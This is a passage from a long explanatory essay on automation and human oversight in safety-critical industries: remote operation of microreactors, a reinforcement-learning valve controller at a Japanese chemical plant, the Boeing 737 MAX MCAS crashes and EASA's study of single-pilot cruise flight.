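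*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) points out that researchers usually judge learned reactor controllers by their average error or by how closely they follow a single planned change in power. They seldom measure how often a controller fails across many situations, which is what a plant owner would need to know.

### Why microreactors need small crews

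A microreactor produces little electricity, so each operator adds a lot to the cost of a megawatt-hour. Suppose three posts must be filled around the clock, which takes about 12.6 full-time staff. If each person costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the crew costs $1.89 million. A 5-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 39,400 megawatt-hours a year, so the crew would add $48 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At a 1,000-megawatt plant, the same crew would add 24 cents. If ten microreactors shared the crew, it would add about $4.80.

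Chatzidakis told Purdue University that one control room "hundreds or thousands of miles away" could monitor several reactors and reduce costs. He said PUR-1 could be used to estimate the saving, which suggests nobody has measured it yet. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) profiles Lauren Fortier, a former naval officer at MIT whose research on remote and autonomous operation is also meant to make nuclear power competitive on price.

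Some likely customers are also in places where it would be hard to keep a crew. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society mentions remote areas, military bases and disaster zones. But small reactors don't always need remote control to share operators. Last Energy is developing a 20-megawatt reactor with a sealed steel containment that nobody would enter during operation. It plans to install these reactors in clusters near data centres and factories. One on-site crew could look after a whole cluster, much as NuScale proposes.

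### Part 57 and the Department of Energy's route

The existing rules require a licensed operator at the controls, so they allow neither a remote crew nor an unattended reactor. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the proposed Part 53 takes account of possible remote operation of microreactors. In January 2026 the society still described Part 57, the planned rules for small reactors and microreactors, as a future regulation. The NRC's deadline for revising its regulations is November 2026.

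Whatever wording the NRC adopts, rules for remote operation would have to settle several questions that do not arise when the crew is in the building:

- How many reactors may one person supervise?
- Which commands may be sent from a distance?
- What must the reactor do if it loses contact?
- How quickly must somebody be able to reach the site?

The NRC has been discussing remote and autonomous operation with the industry. The programme for *Me, Myself, and AI*, its conference session on the subject, lists the chief engineer of Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor as a speaker. The title of another talk, by Andreas Bye of the Halden programme, suggests that keeping a human in the loop "enables faster deployment". That seems plausible, provided the human can do the job.

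Test reactors can also start up without an NRC commercial licence. The Department of Energy authorises them under a pilot programme created in May 2025. By July 2026 four had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis*. The department selected Last Energy in August 2025 and had approved its final safety analysis by October 2026, although a readiness review remained. The programme has moved fast, but reaching criticality is not evidence that a reactor can run without a crew, and commercial plants still need the NRC's approval.

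### A handover, step by step

Suppose a microreactor powers a mine in the far north, and the reactor's operators are 1,000 miles away. One night a coolant temperature begins to differ from what the control software predicts.

First, the software has to detect that something is wrong. The detector at PUR-1 compares each measurement with a prediction and raises an alarm when the gap is too large to be ordinary noise. In an example from Theos and colleagues, 5 per cent of normal checks trigger a false alarm, which at one check a second is 4,320 false alarms a day from a single reactor. If the software waited for five alarms in a row before issuing an alert, there would be less than one false alert a month, assuming the errors were independent, and the wait would be only five seconds. But no threshold helps if the model and the sensors are wrong in the same way, because the prediction and the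 measurement still match.

Next, the software has to alert the operator. This takes about a second if the link works, but the storm that caused the fault may also have cut the link. PUR-1's software can fill gaps in the data by calculating what the reactor should be doing. This is useful for gaps of a few seconds. After an hour without data, the operator could be looking at normal readings that were calculated rather than measured, so the display has to make clear which values are estimates.

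The operator then has to work out what is happening, which is probably the slowest step. An operator watching nine other reactors may not have looked at this one for an hour. The automatic controller may also have been compensating for the fault, which makes the readings look better than they should. There may be nobody at the site who can check, and a storm that affects this reactor may also cause a second one to need the operator's attention.

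Finally, the operator has to take control or shut the reactor down. Shutdown is usually the safer choice for the reactor, but it could leave the mine without power or heat in winter. An operator who isn't sure there is a fault may wait for more evidence. The plant owner could limit the wait by requiring a shutdown unless the operator has found the cause within, say, ten minutes.

A handover protects the plant only if

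time to detect + time to alert + time to understand + time to act < time until damage

If detection takes five seconds, the alert one second, understanding 15 minutes and action one minute, the total is about 16 minutes, and faster communications would barely reduce it.

### When the operator's speed stops mattering

Some designs would stay safe even if the operator never responded. They need an independent protection system that shuts the reactor down without a remote command, and cooling that works without pumps or people. The controller's commands must also be limited so that even the worst one would leave the protection system time to act. If the reactor loses contact with the operator for longer than a set time, it should shut itself down.

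With these features, a slow response means the customer loses electricity, but it does not endanger anyone. The safety case then depends mainly on the reactor's physics and its protection system, as it did for NuScale, and the AI mostly affects how well and how cheaply the reactor runs.

A wrong response could still be dangerous if the operator, or somebody who has broken into the network, can override these protections remotely. One solution is to limit remote commands to those that reduce power or shut the reactor down. Restarting it would then require a person on site, who might have to take a long flight to the mine after a false alarm. Companies will therefore want remote restart, but they should have to provide separate evidence that it is safe.

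The supervisor would still have to decide whether the reactor can restart, arrange inspections of the passive cooling, look for slow deterioration and approve changes to the software. This work is closer to managing maintenance across a group of plants than to working at a control panel, but the supervisor would still need regular simulator practice for emergencies. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society wants better methods for estimating how often people make mistakes when they operate reactors remotely or in small crews.

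### China's ADANES plan

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious plan, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In accelerator-driven designs generally, the core needs extra neutrons from a particle accelerator to sustain a chain reaction. Switching off the accelerator stops the reaction whether or not an operator is present, but the fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

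AI would be involved from design to maintenance. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which lists five layers: shared data, models based on physics, control of the equipment, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The last would be difficult to approve if it means that the software keeps changing during operation.

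So far this has only been announced. China is developing a national facility to serve as an "engineering verification platform" for ADANES, but Zaremba reports no test in which the AI controlled a reactor. The Purdue test took place on a working reactor, though the reactor was much smaller and the task much simpler.

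## An AI system that runs part of a chemical plant

A machine-learning controller at a chemical works in Yokkaichi, Japan, has more authority than any in the reactor projects. Since 2022 it has adjusted two valves on a distillation column during ordinary production. The column separates out butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The works belonged to JSR until April 2022, when JSR sold its rubber business to ENEOS and it became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa Electric, which makes industrial control systems, supplied the AI. Nearly all the published figures come from these companies.

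### Two valves that operators set by hand

Distillation separates liquids by heating them until the one with the lower boiling point turns to vapour. The substances at Yokkaichi boil at similar temperatures, so the column needs close control. The crew had to keep the column's liquid level steady, because swings can spoil the product. They also wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow could disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

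Many industrial valves have a simple automatic controller that follows a fixed formula, known as PID control:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

Here e is the gap between the target and the measurement, and u is the setting sent to the valve. The three terms respond to the present gap, the gap accumulated over time and the speed at which the gap is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. According to Yokogawa (2022), this kind of control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once or the target changes often. The plant also tried more advanced software, which uses a model of the process to adjust the controllers' targets, but it could not control these valves either. Operators therefore set both valves by hand, day and night, judging how each move would affect the level.

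### How the controller learned the job

Like the program in the Purdue test, the Yokkaichi controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. The program doesn't need to be shown the right answers, but someone has to decide what earns a high score.

Yokogawa's announcements do not give the score for this column. A simple version might be

score = −a(level − target)² − b(steam used) − c(impurity)

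where a, b and c set the importance of each aim. If b is too large, the program can earn a good score by saving steam and letting the level wander. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute in Nara developed the algorithm with Yokogawa in 2018, calls the design of this score the key to reinforcement learning.

The algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. Yokogawa tried it on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019, and in 2020 published a test on a simulated chemical plant. The work with JSR began that August and went through four stages:

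1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant from its design information, and the program practised on it.
2. The team ran the trained model on past operating data to see whether its output was stable and what it did when problems occurred.
3. The model received live data and proposed valve settings, which operators typed into the control system. The team checked the quality of the product and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with the instructions.
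4. Engineers connected the model to the control system so that it could set the valves directly.

Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) published a summary of the project from its development stage. It lists the model's inputs as process data such as the feed to the column, the temperature and the amount of product. The test data covered a year of real operation. At that point, the plan was for the AI only to advise and for an operator to judge every setting.

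The test on past data was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the records show how the column responded to the operators' settings, not how it would have responded to the AI's. Shadow running, in which an AI system receives live data but its output changes nothing in the plant, has the same limitation. The stage in which operators typed in the AI's settings gave better evidence because the column responded to those settings, and the operators could still reject them.

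The AI then controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa announced that AI had autonomously run a chemical plant, but the AI controlled only two valves on one column. The company reported that all the product was good enough to ship and that people had to do little more than monitor.

The trial ran in January and February, so it could not show how the controller would perform in summer. After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service and ran for most of a year, through changes of about 40°C in the outside temperature. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced its permanent adoption on 30 March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023).

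The companies' accounts differ on one point. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a routine shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with plant staff, reports that a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. There may have been more than one shutdown. If there was only one, the model that ran for a year was not the one that had passed the 35-day trial.

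### What the AI cannot change

The plant kept its existing interlocks, emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. According to FDMA's summary, the AI's output is also limited to a range that matches the equipment's safe operating limits. The companies planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned, and operators can switch it off.

Independent shutdown equipment makes a controller's mistakes much less dangerous, but the number of mistakes still matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor control pushes a column past a safety limit once in ten years, and the shutdown equipment fails one time in 100 when it is needed. Both would fail together about once in 1,000 years. With the same shutdown equipment, a worse controller that pushed the column past the limit every year would raise that to once in 100 years. These figures hold only if the two fail independently. If both relied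 on the same level sensor, one false reading could make them fail together.

The FDMA summaries also cover a system by ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks that, like Yokogawa's, sends its output straight to the plant. It must warn when conditions are outside the range on which it was trained, a safeguard that Yokogawa's entry does not list. The designers must also limit how often it wrongly reports familiar conditions. Yokogawa's entry requires stable output under various conditions, which is less useful to an operator who has to decide when to stop trusting the system.

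### A 40 per cent saving, by the companies' account

Yokogawa reports that the AI cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. This cut is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use. The comparison also does not show how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning and how much would have come from any controller that could adjust both valves at once, which the staff say a person cannot do.

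I found no independent measurement of the saving. Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* (2022) and European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* both attribute the results to the companies. According to Yokogawa (2025), a panel of engineers from other companies gave FKDPP an industry award in 2025, but an award doesn't verify the saving. The plant's continued use of the controller is the strongest evidence that it works.

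### What the operators do now

The operators used to decide how far to open each valve, but now they watch the AI do it. They were nervous at first, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. During the 35 days, one member of the production team got several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI.

The calls suggest that the process was slow enough for a person to intervene, since the operators had time to telephone a colleague. They also suggest that the operators were not sure they had the authority to intervene. A plant owner should make clear before the trial starts that an operator may always stop the controller without asking.

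The staff now say they are comfortable with the AI and learn new techniques by watching it. One puts its reliability at "100%". The AI works within 5 per cent of the target level. The staff hope to narrow that to 2 per cent, which they expect to reduce the operators' workload further.

The staff say they can stop the AI and go back to normal operation if something goes wrong. For these valves, that means setting them by hand, because conventional automation had failed. The fallback therefore depends on a skill the operators no longer practise every day. ENEOS Materials says it wants AI partly because experienced staff are retiring. An operator who joined after 2022 may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift.

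None of the published accounts reports a test of the operators' skill or readiness since the AI took over. Such a test would be fairly cheap, because the companies already have a simulator of the plant. Once or twice a year, operators could control the simulated column by hand while dealing with a sudden rainstorm or a sticking valve, and the owner could compare their results over time. It may already do something like this. If so, publishing the results would help other plants more than publishing another figure for steam use.

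### From one column to a standard feature

The best-documented successor is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa announced in October 2025 that several AI agents were controlling the plant's unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with chemicals called amines. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the agents were trained on a simulator and then took over the unit section by section, while the plant's interlocks stayed in place. In preliminary results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and operators intervened manually far less often. These are again company figures, and Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reported that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

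ABB sells a comparable system that combines AI with model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan ahead. It runs a cement kiln at Muroran in Japan. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* reports about 80 per cent fewer manual interventions but only 2.2 per cent less heat per unit of product. These results may be a better guide than Yokkaichi's to what a plant that already runs well can expect, though a kiln and a distillation column are hard to compare.

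Yokogawa announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) that AI control became a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system, in November 2026. Plants have installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, according to *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written summary on the French news site Le Fil IA. The summary adds that the AI runs inside the ordinary plant controller and that operators follow it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop.

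This is convenient, but the resemblance could mislead people, because an experienced operator can predict what a PID loop will do much better than what a learned controller will do. The screen should at least show which of the two is running. Each new plant still needs its own simulator, tests and trial period, and a customer who buys AI control as a built-in function may be tempted to skimp on them.

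### Why it was faster than nuclear power

The project took about 17 months from its start to the first day of direct control, and two years and seven months from its start to permanent adoption. NuScale needed five years and eight months to get approval for a smaller crew, a change that involved no AI. Nuclear plants adopted document assistants faster, but those do not control anything.

One reason is the speed of the process. If more liquid leaves a column than enters it, the time before the level moves by a given amount is

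time = volume of liquid to be lost / (outflow − inflow)

Suppose the bottom of a column holds 20 cubic metres when full, and a bad valve setting makes outflow exceed inflow by 2 cubic metres an hour. The level would fall by 5 per cent of its range in half an hour. In a reactor, a large enough control rod error can double the power in seconds.

The usual consequences are also milder. A poor setting at Yokkaichi will most likely waste steam or produce butadiene that the company can't sell. But butadiene is a flammable gas, so a serious leak could kill people. The acid gas at a plant like Fadhili can include hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. The Yokkaichi staff want to use the AI next in polymerisation, the reaction that turns butadiene into rubber. That reaction gives off heat and can run away if cooling fails, so the AI's record on the distillation column would be weak evidence that it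 was safe there.

Independent shutdown systems explain less of the difference, since reactors have them too. But shutting down a distillation column removes most of the danger, while a reactor's fuel still needs cooling after shutdown.

The approval regime probably made the largest difference. An American nuclear plant owner who wanted a learned system to adjust the flow of feedwater would probably need a licence amendment. In their accounts, the Japanese companies mention a subsidy from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and their own safety assessment, but no regulator's approval for the controller. Japan has guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, and FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* explains how they fit with established methods of hazard analysis. The men who led the project at Yokogawa and JSR had met on the committee that wrote the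 guidelines, so they presumably knew what good evidence looked like, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' own statements for most of it.

Yokogawa may soon have to deal with both regimes. In February 2026 it announced an agreement to supply data processing and control systems for Rolls-Royce's small modular reactors. A learned controller in one of those reactors would need far more evidence than the one at Yokkaichi.

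### How a British regulator sees it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain and applies existing law to AI. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so it covers any technology. A company whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risks, including cyber attack, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE hopes that AI risk will eventually stop being novel and companies will manage it like any other risk.

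Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances also come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), and HSE assessors examine their safety reports. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* directs assessors to compare a site's automatic safety equipment with the international standard IEC 61511 or an equivalent. The safety report must show a direct link between that equipment and the hazard it protects against. With a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, the site would have to demonstrate safety through its shutdown equipment, which engineers know how to test. This assessment does not establish whether the crew could still run the column by hand.

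HSE is trying to find out how companies already use AI. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 uses, including some in process control, from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. Respondents named over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks. The survey went out mainly through LinkedIn and anyone could answer, so it can't show how common any use is. The answers also varied in quality. One entry reports that GPT-4 writes safety documents with more than 90 per cent accuracy. It gives "N/A" under assurance, although managers check the documents and the company doesn't use the tool for high-risk work.

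HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. It will also study cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a tool, in major-hazard industries. If the researchers test operators with the AI switched off, they could provide the measurement missing from Yokkaichi.

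## Airline pilots: the Boeing 737 MAX and the proposal to fly with one pilot

Airline pilots sometimes have only seconds to respond when automation does something odd, whereas the operators at Yokkaichi had time to telephone a colleague about their new controller. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct the software's mistakes, and many proposals for AI in control rooms rely on operators in the same way.

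Aircraft manufacturers have also asked European regulators to let one pilot fly and supervise the automation alone in the cockpit for part of a long flight.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

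MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps (panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) fully retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to make MCAS move the stabiliser. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later, so a broken sensor could make it repeat the movement indefinitely. To end the cycle, the crew had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

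### Three flights with the same fault

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this, and about five seconds later it happened again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

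A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several of these movements, the crew noticed what the stabiliser was doing, and the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew finished the flight using manual trim. According to the NTSB, he told an engineer after landing about warnings concerning airspeed, altitude and control feel. The board's account does not mention him reporting the stabiliser problem. At Davis-Besse, too, a crew had found the answer before the Three Mile Island accident, but nobody passed it on to the people who needed it.

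Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and included an instruction to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa four months later, on 10 March 2019. Its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than its right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and about three seconds later the captain partly corrected it. After a second push, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. The aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that somebody had turned the motor back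 on. Five seconds after those adjustments, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches and still lost the aircraft, so knowing the procedure was not enough. Pilots also had to apply it before the stabiliser had moved too far, and understand the fault well enough not to reconnect the motor.

### What Boeing had tested

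Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and classified this as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic". It did so because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement easily, counter it without exceptional skill, readjust the stabiliser immediately and, if the movement continued, follow a procedure they knew from memory. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing told the NTSB that it made them for all its models.

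A failure's classification determines how rare it must be. Certification engineers usually allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Counting on the pilots could therefore make the requirement on the equipment 10,000 times less strict, which helps explain how a function that depended on one sensor at a time was approved.

Boeing tested pilots on this failure, but the test was too easy. Engineers made the stabiliser in a simulator move as MCAS would move it, without simulating the faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose go down. The simulator did not shake the column or warn them that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as would happen with the same sensor fault. The test showed that pilots could handle a moving stabiliser when nothing else seemed wrong. In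 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, and pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator. The hazard classification stayed the same, and the FAA certified the aircraft about a year later.

Boeing also expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped when the pilots used their switches, so a crew could reasonably have thought each time that they had fixed the problem.

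Boeing also left MCAS out of pilot training because it assumed that pilots would treat a malfunction as a familiar runaway stabilizer, according to a summary published by FLYING, an aviation magazine. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a plan to downplay MCAS and records that Boeing rejected an indicator light for it. The Lion Air crew therefore had to diagnose an MCAS malfunction at low altitude, with the stall warning active and no training on the system.

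The 737 MAX needed its pilots to act within seconds, but the evidence that they would was weaker than NuScale's evidence for a smaller crew. NuScale's case also depended much less on people, because its reactors could go 72 hours without an operator.

### The repairs

Boeing's main fix made the aircraft less dependent on the pilots. According to the aviation blog Air101 (2019), the FAA's deputy administrator told a congressional hearing that the revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not operate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also cannot operate a second time unless the problem has completely gone away. The sensor readings on both crashed aircraft differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the comparison alone would probably have prevented both accidents.

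The Flight Test Safety Committee's *JATR Report to FAA Oct 2019* (2019), a commentary on an international review of the certification, supports the same approach of first removing hazards through design and relying on the pilot as little as possible. It also raises poor communication as a possible reason nobody dealt with the consequences when MCAS grew from a fairly benign system into a much more aggressive one.

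The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to test their assumptions about pilots against every alert that a failure could set off, and aircraft to show crews which action was most urgent. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking whether pilots would respond as assumed. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry had found that no satisfactory methods existed.

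Progress on alerts has been slow in Europe too. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to require alerting systems on large airliners already in service to meet its current standard as far as possible, according to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026). EASA published the terms of reference for this work in June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash.

### One pilot in cruise

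European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. According to EASA, only propeller aircraft with nine or fewer passenger seats may fly with one pilot at night or on instruments. Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting.

Under the proposal, which regulators call extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but one could sleep during cruise while the other flew alone. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to EASA for this between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. A possible later step is single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight.

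Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under a procedure called controlled rest, one pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would extend the time alone to 2–2.5 hours, and the other pilot would usually be in a bunk instead of the next seat.

EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at fatigue, boredom and waking up. The other took place in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. According to EASA, it assessed workload, situational awareness and decision-making, among other things, both in normal flight and after failures.

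The lone pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload in normal cruise as comfortable or lower. They were bored, which may be a more serious problem than workload.

### Who notices that the pilot is ill or asleep?

Pilots watch each other for signs of illness, so an aircraft with only one pilot awake needs another way to detect that the pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 study in which a pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated, colleagues took a minute and a half on average to notice, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes.

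Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could monitor a pilot as well as a second pilot can. Cameras can measure how far a pilot's eyelids have closed, though perhaps not reliably through sunglasses. Brain and heart sensors are probably too intrusive for pilots to accept. Software could look for strange inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time in cruise.

Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot is equally likely to fall ill at any moment, they would discover the illness after an average of seven and a half minutes, five times as long as a second pilot would take to notice. They might also miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

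Falling asleep is a more common problem than sudden illness. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. According to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 76.8 per cent of 7,200 European pilots surveyed for the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the figure, but even half that rate would be a serious concern.

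Manufacturers can cite the survey as evidence that pilots need proper sleep, and unions can cite it as evidence that a pilot left alone might nod off. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose each of two pilots has a 1 in 100 chance of nodding off in a given quarter of an hour. Because they have worked the same hours, suppose also that when one is asleep, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the other is too. Both are then asleep in 1 quarter-hour out of 1,000, while a lone pilot is asleep in 1 out of 100. For one pilot to be as safe as two, the lone pilot would have to be a tenth as likely to nod off, or an alarm would have to catch nine lapses out of ten.

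The extra sleep is also modest. In the study's version of the proposal, a rest shift lasts 150 minutes, including time for waking up and a briefing. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, so a pilot who waited for it to pass would have less than two hours to sleep.

### Waking the second pilot

The manufacturers' answer to most problems is that the lone pilot can wake the other one. But a newly woken pilot thinks less clearly and judges their own impairment poorly. A fixed waiting period after waking would deal with this, but pilots in the A350 experiment had trouble sticking to one. Several thought it unrealistic, especially when the captain had been the one asleep.

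In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest. This is the best result for the proposal, but few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again.

Some emergencies happen too fast for any handover. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible. They assumed that aircraft approved for solo flying would start an emergency descent automatically, which would protect the sleeping pilot better than any procedure could.

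Toilet breaks would also be a problem. Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for most of a 150-minute shift. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand the controls to a colleague who might still be half asleep.

### A wrong airport

Each pilot normally checks what the other does. In the A350 experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. This illustrates why a second pilot is useful, but one error in a simulator cannot show how often lone pilots would make such mistakes.

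Software could do some predictable checks, such as whether a runway is long enough, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the rest. A lone pilot would have to check their own decisions, and someone who has misunderstood a situation is likely to misunderstand it again when checking.

When a complex system failed, workload varied a lot between crews and became high for some lone pilots. In the medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited. But the study could not produce detailed criteria for when to call, because the right moment depends on the flight and the pilot's state.

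### EASA's decision

The study concluded that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot during cruise is as safe as flying with two. It did not find that flying with one is less safe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not assess whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. However, whoever proposes a change must provide the evidence, and the manufacturers chose what to share.

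EASA accepted the conclusion, but only for current cockpits. It now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpits", with tools that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness, and to prove them on flights with two pilots before it considers smaller crews. In January 2025 it moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). If it keeps to that date, the decision will come eight to eleven years after the applications.

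This is a sensible hold point because, with two pilots in the cockpit, an airline can compare an alertness monitor's warnings with what the second pilot sees, and a missed warning need not endanger anyone. But these flights can test only the equipment, not how well a person copes after two hours alone, so EASA would still need realistic simulator trials of that before approving the change.

It is hard to say how much the research influenced the delay. EASA changed its timetable several months before the final report, though the simulator experiments were already done. The agency also had a new executive director, and a predecessor who led it for ten years had openly supported the idea of flying with one pilot, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting. The pilots' unions credit their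 own campaign.

### Rest, money and jobs

The manufacturers' public case is mostly about rest and a shortage of pilots. According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, Airbus and Dassault argued that pilots would sleep better in a bunk than in the cockpit, and that those flying alone could meet higher standards of health and experience.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, replies that tired pilots need "better fatigue and rest rules, not fewer pilots", in the words of one of its lawyers (Francis, 2025, *RCO Update*). In ALPA's *European Regulators Prepare for Reduced Crew Operations* (2024), the president of the European Cockpit Association calls the proposal "a gamble with safety" driven only by commercial interests.

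The financial case is less clear than either side implies. The main saving would come from carrying fewer pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues expected no such saving unless regulators also allowed longer shifts, and they found no sign that this was planned. If shift limits stay the same, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and get better-rested pilots at most. Longer shifts could save them money but could also cancel out the benefit of the extra sleep. A manufacturer that argues the change would reduce fatigue should therefore state what working hours it assumes.

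Unions have jobs to protect, and ALPA promises to oppose smaller crews in every form, so evidence is unlikely to change its position. Its claim that two pilots are essential also needs some qualification, because both 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had two pilots, and neither crew could save the aircraft. A second person helps most when they can see something the first has missed, and less when the same confusing alarms overwhelm both. But the study found several jobs that the second pilot does better than any current equipment, and that is a stronger argument for keeping two pilots than the union's slogans.

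Flying the whole trip with one pilot would be much harder to justify. There would be no second pilot to wake, so if the pilot collapsed, the aircraft would have to land itself or someone on the ground would have to land it. EASA's companion study looked at small commercial aircraft that already fly with one pilot. Their record is useful, but an accident in one of them kills far fewer people than the loss of an airliner.

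### Who takes the blame

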